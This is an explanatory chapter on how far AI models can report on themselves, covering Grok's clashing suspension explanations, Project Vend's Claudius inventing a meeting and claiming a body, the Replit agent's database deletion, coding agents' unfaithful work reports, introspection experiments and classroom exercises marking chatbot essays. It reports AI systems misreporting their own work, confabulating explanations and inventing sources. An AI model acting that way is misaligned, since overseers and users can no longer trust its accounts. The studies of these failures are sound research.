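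The last answer was false and contradicted all the others. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended", according to *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims*. He didn't say what the error was, and X's press team did not immediately reply to The Hill. So one of Grok's explanations could be partly right, but Grok had no way to tell which.

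Grok's replies were not based on X's record of why it made the suspension. They offered plausible causes based partly on real material, such as X's rules and a July 2025 incident in which Grok had posted offensive content. Anyone who saw only one reply would have found it specific and believable. Comparing the replies across languages showed that the explanations were guesses. Agreement between them would not have proved an explanation true, since a chatbot can repeat the same error consistently, as Kimi did when it falsely claimed to be Claude.

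### A shopkeeper in a blue blazer

The three models above lacked a fact about themselves, but the model in Anthropic's *Project Vend* contradicted one that was in its instructions. Its system prompt included the words "You are a digital agent". For about a month in 2025, the model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. It ordered stock, set prices and exchanged messages with customers, while staff from the AI safety company Andon Labs did the physical work.

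On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee named Sarah, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another supplier. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

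It was April Fool's Day, which gave Claudius a way to explain its behavior. Its notes recorded a meeting at which security staff told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human, as a joke. No such meeting took place. Claudius gave this explanation to the employees and went back to normal work.

Anthropic says it doesn't understand what triggered the episode. The shop's full history was too long for the context window, so Claudius relied on notes, and a missing record of earlier exchanges may have made it easier to invent Sarah. The claims about a body need another explanation. The system prompt called Claudius a digital agent but also described it as "the owner of a vending machine", with a name, an email address and a home office. In ordinary text, nearly everyone who fits that description is a human who could deliver an order in person.

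Anthropic's *The persona selection model* cites Claudius's claim about the blazer as an example of an assistant describing itself as human. On this theory, a model learns many characters from its training data, and the context determines which one it plays. This fits Claudius's behavior, since its messages increasingly resembled a human shopkeeper's after the first false detail. The theory explains how a model could slip into such a role, but it doesn't explain why Claudius did so on 31 March.

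### Questions that supply the answer

After the rollback worked, Lemkin publicly asked why Replit had "lied". The agent lied only if it knew the rollback would work and hid this. When someone asks a chatbot "Why did you lie?", the question becomes part of the text from which the chatbot predicts its reply. In writing, the reply to such a question is usually a confession, an excuse or a denial, and much less often an explanation that the available evidence doesn't show whether anyone lied.

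The Replit agent's replies followed this pattern. When Lemkin pressed it about what had happened, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. When asked to score its bad behaviour, it gave itself 95 out of 100. A log can record which commands ran and when, but it can't record panic, and the score has no defined scale. Both replies are what one would expect from a remorseful employee. Whether a model can report on its internal computation at all is a separate question.

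The questions in the table are invented, but they resemble those in the cases above.

| Leading question | What it takes for granted | Question that leaves this open |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you lie about the rollback? | The agent knew that it would work. | Which document says whether a rollback restores this database? |
| Why did you panic? | The agent was in a state of panic. | Which commands ran before the deletion? |
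| What did you post that got you suspended? | A post caused the suspension. | Has X published a reason? |
| Why are you hiding your real version? | The model knows its version. | Which model does the service's log name? |

Li and colleagues describe a user asking Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, in Chinese whether the Chinese company Baidu had developed it. Bard said yes, then denied that Google had developed it, and kept naming Baidu when the user switched to English. The first question suggested the wrong answer, and Bard's reply then became context for its later ones.

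Models accept some suggested identities more often than others. The survey of 190 models also included the question "Are you X?" for ten real assistants, leaving out each model's own family, and for three invented ones, Meridian-4, Solace and Cobalt. The invented names were included to measure how readily a model says yes to anything. Models said yes to "Are you Qwen?" most often, and almost none said yes to Mistral or Llama.

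Some models also admit to faults that nobody trained into them. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested three ordinary models with 40 questions on each of four traits, such as promoting themselves or inventing citations. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed in 17.5–20% of cases, while two Qwen models did so in 0–2.5%. The citation result is hard to interpret because an ordinary model may well invent citations without special training, which would make its confession true.

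A document that contradicts the user's premise doesn't always help either. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave coding agents files whose documentation contradicted something the user insisted on. OpenAI's Codex went along with the false claim every time without mentioning the contradiction. Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never did this in six replies each. Gemini 3.5 Flash did it in three of six replies in Google's own program and in all six in another, so the software around a model can affect how easily a user misleads it.

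### Giving the model its records

The evidence partly supports the view that all these cases result from missing information rather than an inability of models to describe themselves. On this view, a model given its documentation, instructions and logs should be able to report accurately.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how models behaved in nine tests and asked the models to predict the results. One test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each school subject when a user objected. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly predicted a rate of 0% in every subject. The researchers scored predictions by their correlation with actual behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relationship.

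| What the predictor received | Who predicted | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| The model's past behaviour | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's past behaviour | A different model, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |

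Records helped the models predict their own behaviour, but they helped an outside model at least as much. The models seem to have drawn on a general picture of AI assistants and adjusted it in their own favour. When they had only a description, they predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a typical AI agent. Larger models were no better at identifying their own tendencies, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

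Reporting finished work is easier than predicting future conduct, and coding agents' reports can be checked because software records each of their actions. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with those records. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond them. That figure includes reports whose unsupported claims may have been true, so it isn't a rate of false reports.

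Of the claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them, 69% overstated success. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong place, and wrote "Done". Outright pretence appears to be much rarer. In the 12 short tasks in *Low-Cost Assays*, most agents never reported a job as finished after taking a shortcut.

An agent can correct an error when a question prompts it to check its records. One agent reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14, although it had added only 4. When the user asked how that had happened, the agent listed the files, counted 10 and corrected the report. It had access to the files when it wrote the report but hadn't checked them.

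A second model can do this checking. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report with its records and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 60% of them. When a procedure guided it through the usual kinds of error, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

Even an accurate report leaves out most of the work. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 programming sessions and found that agents' reports referred to about one action in eleven. A summary has to omit routine steps, but a reader can't tell from it whether the omitted steps included deleting a file.

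Who writes the log also matters. A program that records each command as it runs gives the model an independent record to consult. Claudius instead wrote its own notes, which described a meeting that never happened.

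## A model that explains its own arithmetic wrongly

A program can log every command that an agent runs, but no such log shows how a model worked out a sum, so a user who wants to know can only ask the model. In March 2025, the Anthropic researchers who traced the Karpathy error also reported asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it said that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9.

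That method is correct and does give 95, but the model had used a different one.

### Two paths to 95

The researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. Some features responded to numbers of roughly a certain size, and others to exact last digits. The diagram for 36 + 59 shows the two kinds working in parallel.

| Path | What goes in | What comes out |
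|---|---|---|
| Rough size | A number near 36 and a number near 60 | A total near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 | A total ending in 5 |

The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The rough path's estimate can be off by up to four and still lead to the right answer, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart.

The last-digit path relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, which many people also have. Its feature for 6 + 9 was active even in text with no visible sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so predicting the year of volume 36 means adding 36 to 1959, and the last digits of those numbers are 6 and 9. When the researchers swapped the 6 + 9 feature for a 9 + 9 feature, the predicted year changed from 1995, which is correct, to 1998. This is good evidence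 that these features help do the addition.

### Why the explanation sounds right

The researchers also traced how the model produced 95 in the conversation where they had asked about its method, and they found the same features. The model's explanation therefore didn't describe how it had reached that answer. The model was right that 6 and 9 matter for the last digit, but it used a rough estimate of the total instead of carrying.

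The way the model learned to add differs from the way it learned to explain addition. When it learned to add, training rewarded any internal process that made "95" more likely after "36+59=". It learned to explain addition from text in which people describe their own working, such as carrying the one. After the question "How did you get that?", this schoolbook method is by far the most likely continuation. Ordinary training doesn't compare such an explanation with the model's activations, so a wrong explanation goes uncorrected.

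A reader has no way to notice this error, because the answer is right and the method the model describes is valid. Only the claim that the model used that method is false. By contrast, a reader could catch a false birthplace by checking a faculty page.

The steps a model writes before its answer can be more truthful, because the model then predicts its answer from text that includes them. In one case, the researchers found that Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 much as its written steps described. But when it needed the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the tracing suggested it had guessed. In another case, a user suggested an answer and the model adjusted its steps to reach it. Anthropic describes this possibility as "fabricating a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion".

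### What would count as introspection

One wrong explanation of a sum can't show that models can never report on themselves. Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers who traced the addition, later ran experiments to find out when they can. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four requirements for introspection.

| Requirement | A report that fails it |
|---|---|
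| It is accurate. | The model says it carried the 1. |
| It would change if the internal state changed. | The model says it is a transformer because developers trained it to say so. |
| It doesn't come from reading the model's own output. | The model notices from its odd replies that someone has tricked it. |
| The model registers the state before putting it into words. | Something pushes the model towards the word "love", and it writes, "I am thinking about love." |

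The last requirement is the hardest to test, and Lindsey doesn't claim to have shown directly that any model meets it.

### Predicting their own answers

An earlier paper, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), tested whether a model knows something about itself that an outsider can't learn. The researchers asked models about answers they had not yet given, such as what the second letter of their reply would be if they were asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". The researchers could check the prediction by asking the model the original question separately.

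At first, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common outcome. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. They tested both on new kinds of question.

| Model whose answers were predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
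| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More training examples didn't close the gap; GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama's behaviour levelled off at 35.2%. In a second experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour (35.4%) more often than its old behaviour (21.7%), although nobody had trained it on predictions about the new behaviour.

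Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then reads off the answer's second letter. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. It would also limit what we can learn from this kind of introspection. A model that simulates its answer to 36 + 59 can predict that it will write "95" without having any information about how it adds.

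The advantage also disappeared on a question that matters more to users, whether a hint or an objection would sway Llama's answer. Llama predicted this with 74.5% accuracy and GPT-4o with 76.5%.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that Llama and GPT-4o might predict each other badly simply because they are very different models. A fairer test would compare a model's predictions about itself with a near twin's predictions about it. Their 21 open models included some that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

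They tested knowledge of grammar, which they could measure in two ways. For a pair of sentences S₁ and S₂, the direct measure is the model's own preference:

direct = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The second measure comes from asking the model which sentence is better English:

reported = log P("1") − log P("2")

The model can reply "1" or "2", and the researchers averaged over both orders of the sentences. If a model can introspect, its reported preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match its twin's.

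Once Song and colleagues allowed for how similar two models were, a model had no advantage in reporting on itself. Even within one model, the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25 on the grammar questions where models disagreed. A simpler task, choosing the more likely next word, gave the same result. The models usually answered both kinds of grammar question correctly, so they had understood the questions. Much as with addition, the knowledge a model uses to write sentences seems partly separate from the knowledge it uses to talk about them.

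The two studies can both be right. Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, and Song and colleagues did not, so the ability may exist only after training. This fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models without this training predicted themselves poorly. Training a near twin of Llama to predict Llama could settle the matter, but neither study did this. However, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own likely behaviour without special training, although the ability doesn't carry over easily from one task or model to another.

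People also ask chatbots whether they wrote a particular text. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 70B with one-sentence news summaries. The model put the probability that it had written a summary at 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and almost zero for human ones. But it was about as confident that it had written its base model's summaries, and it gave a probability of only 0.05 for summaries it had written in the character of a pirate. Its answer depended on whether a text resembled the assistant's usual style, so it is weak evidence about who wrote an essay.

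### Planting a thought

Lindsey's main experiment changes the model's internal state and tests whether its report changes too. For the word "bread", it works as follows.

1. The researcher records the model's activations for the request "Tell me about bread", just before the reply begins.
2. The researcher subtracts the average activations for the same request about other words. What remains is a pattern, v, for bread.
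3. The researcher tells the model that someone may inject thoughts into it and asks whether it detects one. Meanwhile, a program adds the pattern to the model's activations h at one layer, with strength α:

h′ = h + α × v

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a thought before naming the word, so it couldn't have worked out the answer from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and it never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one. The injections also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

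The other 80% of trials failed in various ways. With "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean remained calm. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, with no mention of injected thoughts, just two of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept. Even in successful trials, the model added details that Lindsey could not verify and that may be confabulated, such as how intense the thought felt.

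In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the pattern for bread into the activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the visible text. In this case, relying on that state led to a false account, because Lindsey had written the word.

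### What the model detects

Researchers repeated the injection experiment in 2026 and disagree mainly about what a "yes" means. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two very large open models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies at the most sensitive layer, but it did not name the right concept more than 13.9% of the time at any layer. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 405B were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none.

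The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't tell what it is, and then supply a common, concrete word. They compare this to a 1977 account of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and make up the content afterwards. Claude's explanation of its addition resembles the making up.

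Some of the reports may also come from a general tendency to say yes. In a setting where Qwen detected injections well, it also answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. It said yes more often for real injections, so this bias explains only part of the result.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) are more sceptical in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. In Lindsey's design, the model's state is unusual in every trial with an injection, so a correct "yes" could mean that the model detected the injection or only that it detected something unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which a strange prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third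 answer, the models still couldn't reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injection.

This is a strong objection to the claim that models monitor their own activations, but not to a weaker one. A model can meet Lindsey's definition by registering only one property of its state, such as that it is out of place. Singh and colleagues also could not run their test on Lindsey's Claude models, because outsiders can't alter those models' activations. They accept that training could probably teach a model to make the distinction. Training does help with detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Rivera and Africa in which light additional training raised detection to as much as 95.5% and correct naming to 71.2%, on concepts that the training had not included.

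Even near-perfect detection of altered activations may require little self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. They also trained a simple classifier to identify that sentence from the model's activations just before it answered. The table shows how often the model and the classifier were right. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

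| Stage of training | Classifier | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The classifier got 37.2% right even before training began, when the model's weights were still random. This kind of alteration therefore leaves a trace that is easy to read, and a model that learns to read it may not have access to anything else about its own computation. The results from the middle of training also show that a model's activations can contain information its answers don't use, as with the models that detected an unfamiliar name and wrote a biography anyway.

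Accuracy also depended heavily on where the researchers made the change. When they made it at a slightly later layer, the finished model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%. All these experiments involve artificial disturbances, and detecting one is much simpler than describing the two paths a model uses for ordinary addition.

### Which of these people do you know better?

A model would help readers of a biography most by reporting whether it has any facts about the person. Li and Shi tested whether models can do this, alongside NameRank, their measure of how many of 36 models can state a specific fact about someone. They gave 3,350 pairs, drawn from 400 real people and things and 30 invented ones, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each pair, the models had to choose which one they knew more about, or answer "equal" or "neither".

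A standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns such choices into a ranking. It gives each name a strength s, chosen so that the probability of preferring name i to name j is

P(i over j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

If Andrej Karpathy had a strength of 9 and Ilse Varnholt a strength of 1, a model would choose Karpathy 90% of the time. Li and Shi's version also allows for ties.

They then measured how closely each model's ranking correlated with three others.

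| Each model's ranking compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The rankings from the other two models | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| The share of the 36 models that know the name | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| How fully the model itself had described the names it knew | −0.09 to 0.04 |

Li and Shi conclude that the models' self-reports reflected how prominent a name is in text, which the models had all learned, rather than the facts each model had stored. A model's self-report could therefore indicate good knowledge of a celebrity even if the model had stored fewer facts about that person than about a minor software developer.

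The detailed results narrow this conclusion. The last row of the table is weak evidence, because the score for how fully a model described someone depends on how detailed the reference text was, and each model described each name only once. Li and Shi warn against using that score to compare depth of knowledge between names. When a model knew one name in a pair and not the other, it chose the right one 63–74% of the time, chose the wrong one only 9–14% of the time, and usually abstained in the remaining cases.

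The most revealing pairs are those in which the model didn't know the more famous name. A model that chose by fame alone would pick that name, but the three models did so at most 9% of the time. They abstained on 35–64% of these pairs, of which there were only 109 across all three models. In 684 pairs of an invented name and a known one, a model chose the invented name only once.

So these models' claims are a fairly good guide to whether they know a person at all, but may not show how much they know. A chatbot that claims to know a laureate well may still get the laureate's birthday wrong. An internal signal for familiar names, like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, could produce this pattern, though Li and Shi didn't look for one.

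### "I'm 90% sure"

A user can also ask how sure the model is of a particular answer. This stated confidence can be poorly calibrated even when the model's next-token probabilities are well calibrated, as they tend to be in base models. A base model that gives "Hamburg" a probability of 0.11 as Varnholt's birthplace will not necessarily write "I'm 11% sure", because it produces those words by predicting text too.

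In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues tested whether models could predict, before answering a factual question, whether they would get it right. Binder and colleagues report that several studies have found some evidence that models trained to make such predictions remain calibrated on new kinds of question. Kadavath's team also checked whether a model predicted its own knowledge better than another model did, with mixed but generally positive results. The models Kadavath's team tested were about as capable as GPT-3, and far stronger ones have since replaced them.

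Binder and colleagues' results suggest how much training can help a model predict its own answers. If a model asked to name an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict with 70% confidence that the second letter will be "a". For Llama 3.1 70B, the average gap between such predictions and its real behaviour fell from 23.0 points to 8.7 after training on its own answers. For another model trained on Llama's answers, the gap fell only to 21.3. However, these predictions were about what the model would write, and a model can be certain of its answer and still be wrong about the facts.

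More recent models still misjudge how likely they are to be right. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four of them with stated penalties for wrong answers. The models didn't have to give their chances as a percentage, but they did have to act on an estimate of them, and they were overconfident.

Comparing a model's answers from separate conversations, much as in Kalai and colleagues' two-answer check, doesn't depend on its introspection. Asking "Are you sure?" in the same conversation is less useful, since the model may abandon a correct answer just because it was questioned.

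## Classes that marked a chatbot's essays and biographies

A chatbot's own estimate of its reliability is often wrong, so someone else has to check what it writes. Since 2023, many teachers have had students mark a chatbot's text as if a classmate had handed it in. Most published accounts are short reports by the teachers themselves, with no comparison group and seldom a full list of errors. They are poor evidence of how often chatbots make errors, but they show which errors a reader with a particular kind of knowledge can notice.

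### Sixty-three essays at Elon University

In 2023, C. W. Howell, who taught religious studies at Elon University, began to catch students using ChatGPT to write their essays. Many of the essays quoted nonexistent books or misrepresented real ones. One student had used ChatGPT in good faith for research and copied its fake sources into an otherwise honest paper. As Howell explains in *To Educate Students about AI, Make Them Use It*, many students thought the chatbot was an infallible search engine. He required all his students to use ChatGPT rather than banning it.

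1. Each student gave ChatGPT the same prompt, written by Howell, and got an essay back.
2. The student graded the essay as a professor would, leaving at least five comments on it.
3. The student then answered Howell's questions. Had ChatGPT invented any sources, and how did the student find out? Had it used any sources correctly, or got any real ones wrong? Was the argument persuasive or shallow?

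All 63 essays contained errors and invented information. In Marketplace's *What happened when an entire class of college students had ChatGPT write* (2023), Howell said he had expected problems in most of them but not in every one. One student, Cal Baker, found a real chapter title credited to the wrong person and an article that seemed not to exist, though its argument was one the named author might have made. Other essays gave page numbers for books that did not exist. Baker gave the essay a failing grade, and another student, Fayrah Stylianopoulos, gave hers a D.

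Howell did not publish the number of errors per essay, and a fairly moderate error rate can put at least one error in all 63 essays. Suppose each essay has ten details to check, such as authors, titles and quotations, and each is wrong 37% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that an essay has at least one error is then 1 − 0.63¹⁰, or 99%, and there is about an even chance that all 63 essays have one. Everyone also used the same prompt, so the class repeated one test 63 times.

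Most of the students were surprised, and many came away less impressed by ChatGPT. In *Don't Want Students to Rely on ChatGPT?*, Howell reports that one later tried to talk a classmate out of using AI for homework. He hoped the exercise would protect students against relying too much on ChatGPT, and he thought it had restored their confidence in their own minds. Some AI enthusiasts complained that he should have required GPT-4, a stronger model, or taught better prompting. Howell replied that most people didn't know these options existed. That is a good reason to teach with the chatbot students use, but it means the result doesn't describe even the best models of 2023.

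Stylianopoulos noticed that the chatbot essay she marked kept repeating the wording of the prompt and seemed written to reach a "right answer" rather than to give an opinion. In her part of the article with Howell, Stylianopoulos (2023) wrote that "sequential plausibility is not the same thing as truth", which is still true of next-token prediction. She concluded that students are much smarter than language models, and worried that people who relied on the models would start to think like them. One bad essay was weak evidence for that comparison, and models have improved a great deal since.

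### A D for Frederick Douglass

Howell's students could identify an invented book by searching for it. A class at James Madison University could draw on half a semester spent studying the abolitionist Frederick Douglass. In spring 2023, the historian Jonathan S. Jones asked ChatGPT for an essay about Douglass and the American Civil War. He gave it a D and handed it to the students, who had already read Douglass's autobiographies, speeches and letters.

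The lesson plan, Jones's *ChatGPT Frederick Douglass Exercise* (2023), takes about half an hour. Jones spends five minutes introducing the essay and its grade, and two explaining the task. Three groups then edit the essay in a shared document for about 20 minutes. One group covers slavery and abolition, another the Civil War, and the third Reconstruction, the period after the war. In the last five minutes, students name one factual error, one edit they made and their main conclusion.

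In Clio and the Contemporary's *How to use ChatGPT in the history classroom* (2023), Jones reported that they found many factual errors, but he didn't list them. The first row of the table shows his one detailed example, a missing piece of context, which he described in an article for the American Historical Association (2023). The other two rows come from comparing the essay with historical records.

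| ChatGPT's essay | The record | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Douglass was born in 1818. | He spent most of his life without knowing his birth date. | Missing context |
| He met President Lincoln in 1862 to discuss black soldiers. | They first met in August 1863. | False date |
| His arguments convinced Lincoln to issue the Emancipation Proclamation. | Lincoln issued it on 1 January 1863, seven months before they met. | Impossible cause |

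Douglass first met Lincoln in August 1863. In a letter written that week, *Frederick Douglass to George L. Stearns, August 12, 1863*, he reported that he had just seen the president "for the first time". He had gone to protest discrimination against black soldiers, according to the Library of Congress' *Lincoln and Frederick Douglass*. ChatGPT had the right people and nearly the right subject, but it dated the meeting a year too early and presented it as the cause of the proclamation. Its closing paragraph repeated that Douglass had greatly influenced Lincoln's views on emancipation.

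Jones doesn't mention whether any group caught this. He wrote that ChatGPT had produced the essay without "hallucinating" fake information, although his lesson plan refers to significant factual errors. He apparently used the word only for things made up from nothing, such as the books in Howell's essays. Jones hadn't asked for references or an argument, so ChatGPT didn't have to write a bibliography.

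Only someone who knows the subject could make the students' comment on 1818. A fact-by-fact check such as FActScore would only mark the year as supported. In *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*, the American writing teacher Mark Marino describes his assignment on omissions, "What ChatGPT Left Out".

People who know a subject can also spot wrong emphasis. In a course on LGBTQ history at Chapman University, one AI essay stated that lesbian subcultures "flourished" in response to the restrictive norms of postwar America. A student objected that they had formed as a means of survival. Other students found the essays too neat and polite. In *Against Tasks and Hallucinations*, their teacher, Hodges (2025), thought the essays tended to turn every change into progress, as an uncritical historian would.

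Students can acquire this kind of knowledge on a much smaller topic. In spring 2023, the librarians Bridges and Park asked a class at Oregon State University to compare ChatGPT's work with Wikipedia articles the students had just researched and written. *Exploring ChatGPT with Undergraduate Students* reports that all but one found inaccuracies. For example, ChatGPT had made up the chapter titles of a bestselling book and added waterfalls to a Michigan river that has none, which few other readers would have doubted.

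### Students as the subject

People can spot errors in a biography of themselves, such as the wrong university, without doing any research. In one exercise, a teacher of public relations writing asked students to write a factual sketch of themselves in up to 100 words, then have ChatGPT turn it into a 300-word essay. ChatGPT therefore had to add at least 200 words with no other information about the student. The teacher, who writes under the pen name Lana Lynx, first tried the exercise on herself in *ChatGPT Hallucination Effect Illustrated*.

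| Lynx's sketch | ChatGPT's essay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A doctorate from "LSU" | Louisiana State University | Kept, with the name spelled out |
| A master's degree from "KSU" | Kent State University | False; it was Kansas State |
| Born in Kyrgyzstan | "Born and raised" there | Added; the sketch doesn't mention where she grew up |
| Nothing about her courses | Students often call them "life-altering" | Invented praise |

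Anyone comparing the essay with the sketch could find the praise and the added upbringing, because neither is in the sketch. Only someone who knew Lynx's career could catch the Kent State error, because the name fits the abbreviation. The rest of the essay was mostly padding about resilience and the power of education. Like the letters of recommendation that Sun and colleagues tested, the essay needed achievements that the model had not been given.

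Lynx called the wrong university forgivable and admitted she was flattered, and the essay impressed her students. So people can recognise a made-up detail about themselves at once and still not mind it, especially when it is a compliment. Lynx published before her students handed in their own versions, so their reactions to those are unknown.

The other version gives the chatbot only a name. In a 15-to-20-minute exercise from Carnegie Mellon University's *Responsible Use of Generative AI in the Classroom*, students in groups of two or three tell each other only their names. Each student asks ChatGPT who a classmate is and uses the answer to introduce that classmate to the group. The classmate then points out what is right and wrong. The group can also ask about the person's favourite food and sports. At the end, the students discuss whether they would put the biography on LinkedIn or in a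 cover letter.

Older versions of ChatGPT could invent an entire career when they had no sketch to work from. The journalist Maggie Harrison and her colleagues at the news site Futurism asked it for their own biographies. Hers included a degree from MIT, several influential books and a place on Forbes's "30 under 30" list, all false. Monperrus checked his own biography in the same way, but he needed a systematic list of errors to compare 33 models, whereas a student can spot an invented biography from a single false detail, such as the MIT degree.

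This makes the exercise quick and memorable, but the student learns little about omissions. A model that leaves out someone's work as a volunteer firefighter has hardly failed if nobody has published anything about it. The Douglass class, by contrast, could reasonably expect an essay on a famous man to cover what historians consider important about him.

### Errors that marking finds and errors it misses

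An invented quotation is one of the easiest errors to demonstrate, because students can check the cited source. One of Hodges's AI essays quoted James Baldwin on how "the LGBTQ community found strength in unity", with a year and a page number. One student knew enough history to see that Baldwin had died long before the term "LGBTQ" was in use. Another found that the quotation wasn't in the cited source, which required only access to the book. Other students noticed a page number given for a film and the historian George Chauncey described as a sociologist.

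Another student asked ChatGPT where it had found a quotation. It replied that the quotation was fictional and had been generated "for illustrative purposes". The student could confirm by searching that the quotation was fictional, but nothing in the conversation supported ChatGPT's explanation of why it had generated it.

Readers tend to miss false details when they know nothing about a subject. In *Teaching with Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines?*, a teaching guide first released in 2025, Bergstrom and West warn that the less we know about a subject, the more credible ChatGPT seems. They compare this to what the novelist Michael Crichton called Gell-Mann amnesia, in which an expert sees the mistakes in a newspaper's coverage of their own field, then turns the page and trusts the rest. A student who has just corrected a biography of Douglass may then trust a biography of someone the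 course didn't cover. The exercise can't reveal this because the teacher chose a subject the class knows.

Even specialists can miss a model's errors about their own work. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists judged a model's answers to questions about their own papers. They readily noticed wrong or incomplete answers, but a list of error types then seemed to help them find problems they had overlooked, particularly subtle hallucinations and faulty citations.

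A class that looks for errors also gets a distorted picture of how often a chatbot is right. In *Spot the Error*, Moghaddam (2025) asks a chatbot a question about language learning and deliberately keeps an imperfect answer for 50 linguistics students at the University of Toronto Scarborough to correct. Even if only one answer in ten were seriously wrong, the class would see a wrong one every time. Choosing answers this way helps students practise criticism, and they also discuss whether each suspected error really is one, but they can't learn from the exercise how far to trust the next answer.

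One error also doesn't make the rest of a text false. The student who found the page number for a film wrote that the whole essay had "lost credibility", although its information about the event was accurate. A simple remedy is to have students look for accurate statements as well as errors. In a January 2023 exercise in *Teaching Innovations that Embrace ChatGPT*, Magruder asks groups to identify which statements are correct and which are wrong or misleading, and to support each verdict with evidence from the literature. In *The ChatGPT Fact-Check*, Holzmann, Anand and Payumo (2025) also use errors to teach science students to weigh evidence, while showing them that a chatbot can be a quick way into a new topic.

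Conclusions drawn from marking chatbot essays can become outdated. After an early class produced 22 AI essays, their teacher said in Inside Higher Ed that such essays were "nothing to worry about" and that the technology was unlikely to be good enough any time soon. By 2024, one of Hodges's students thought that early ChatGPT had been "stupid" but that its writing was now sometimes impossible to recognise.

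### After web search

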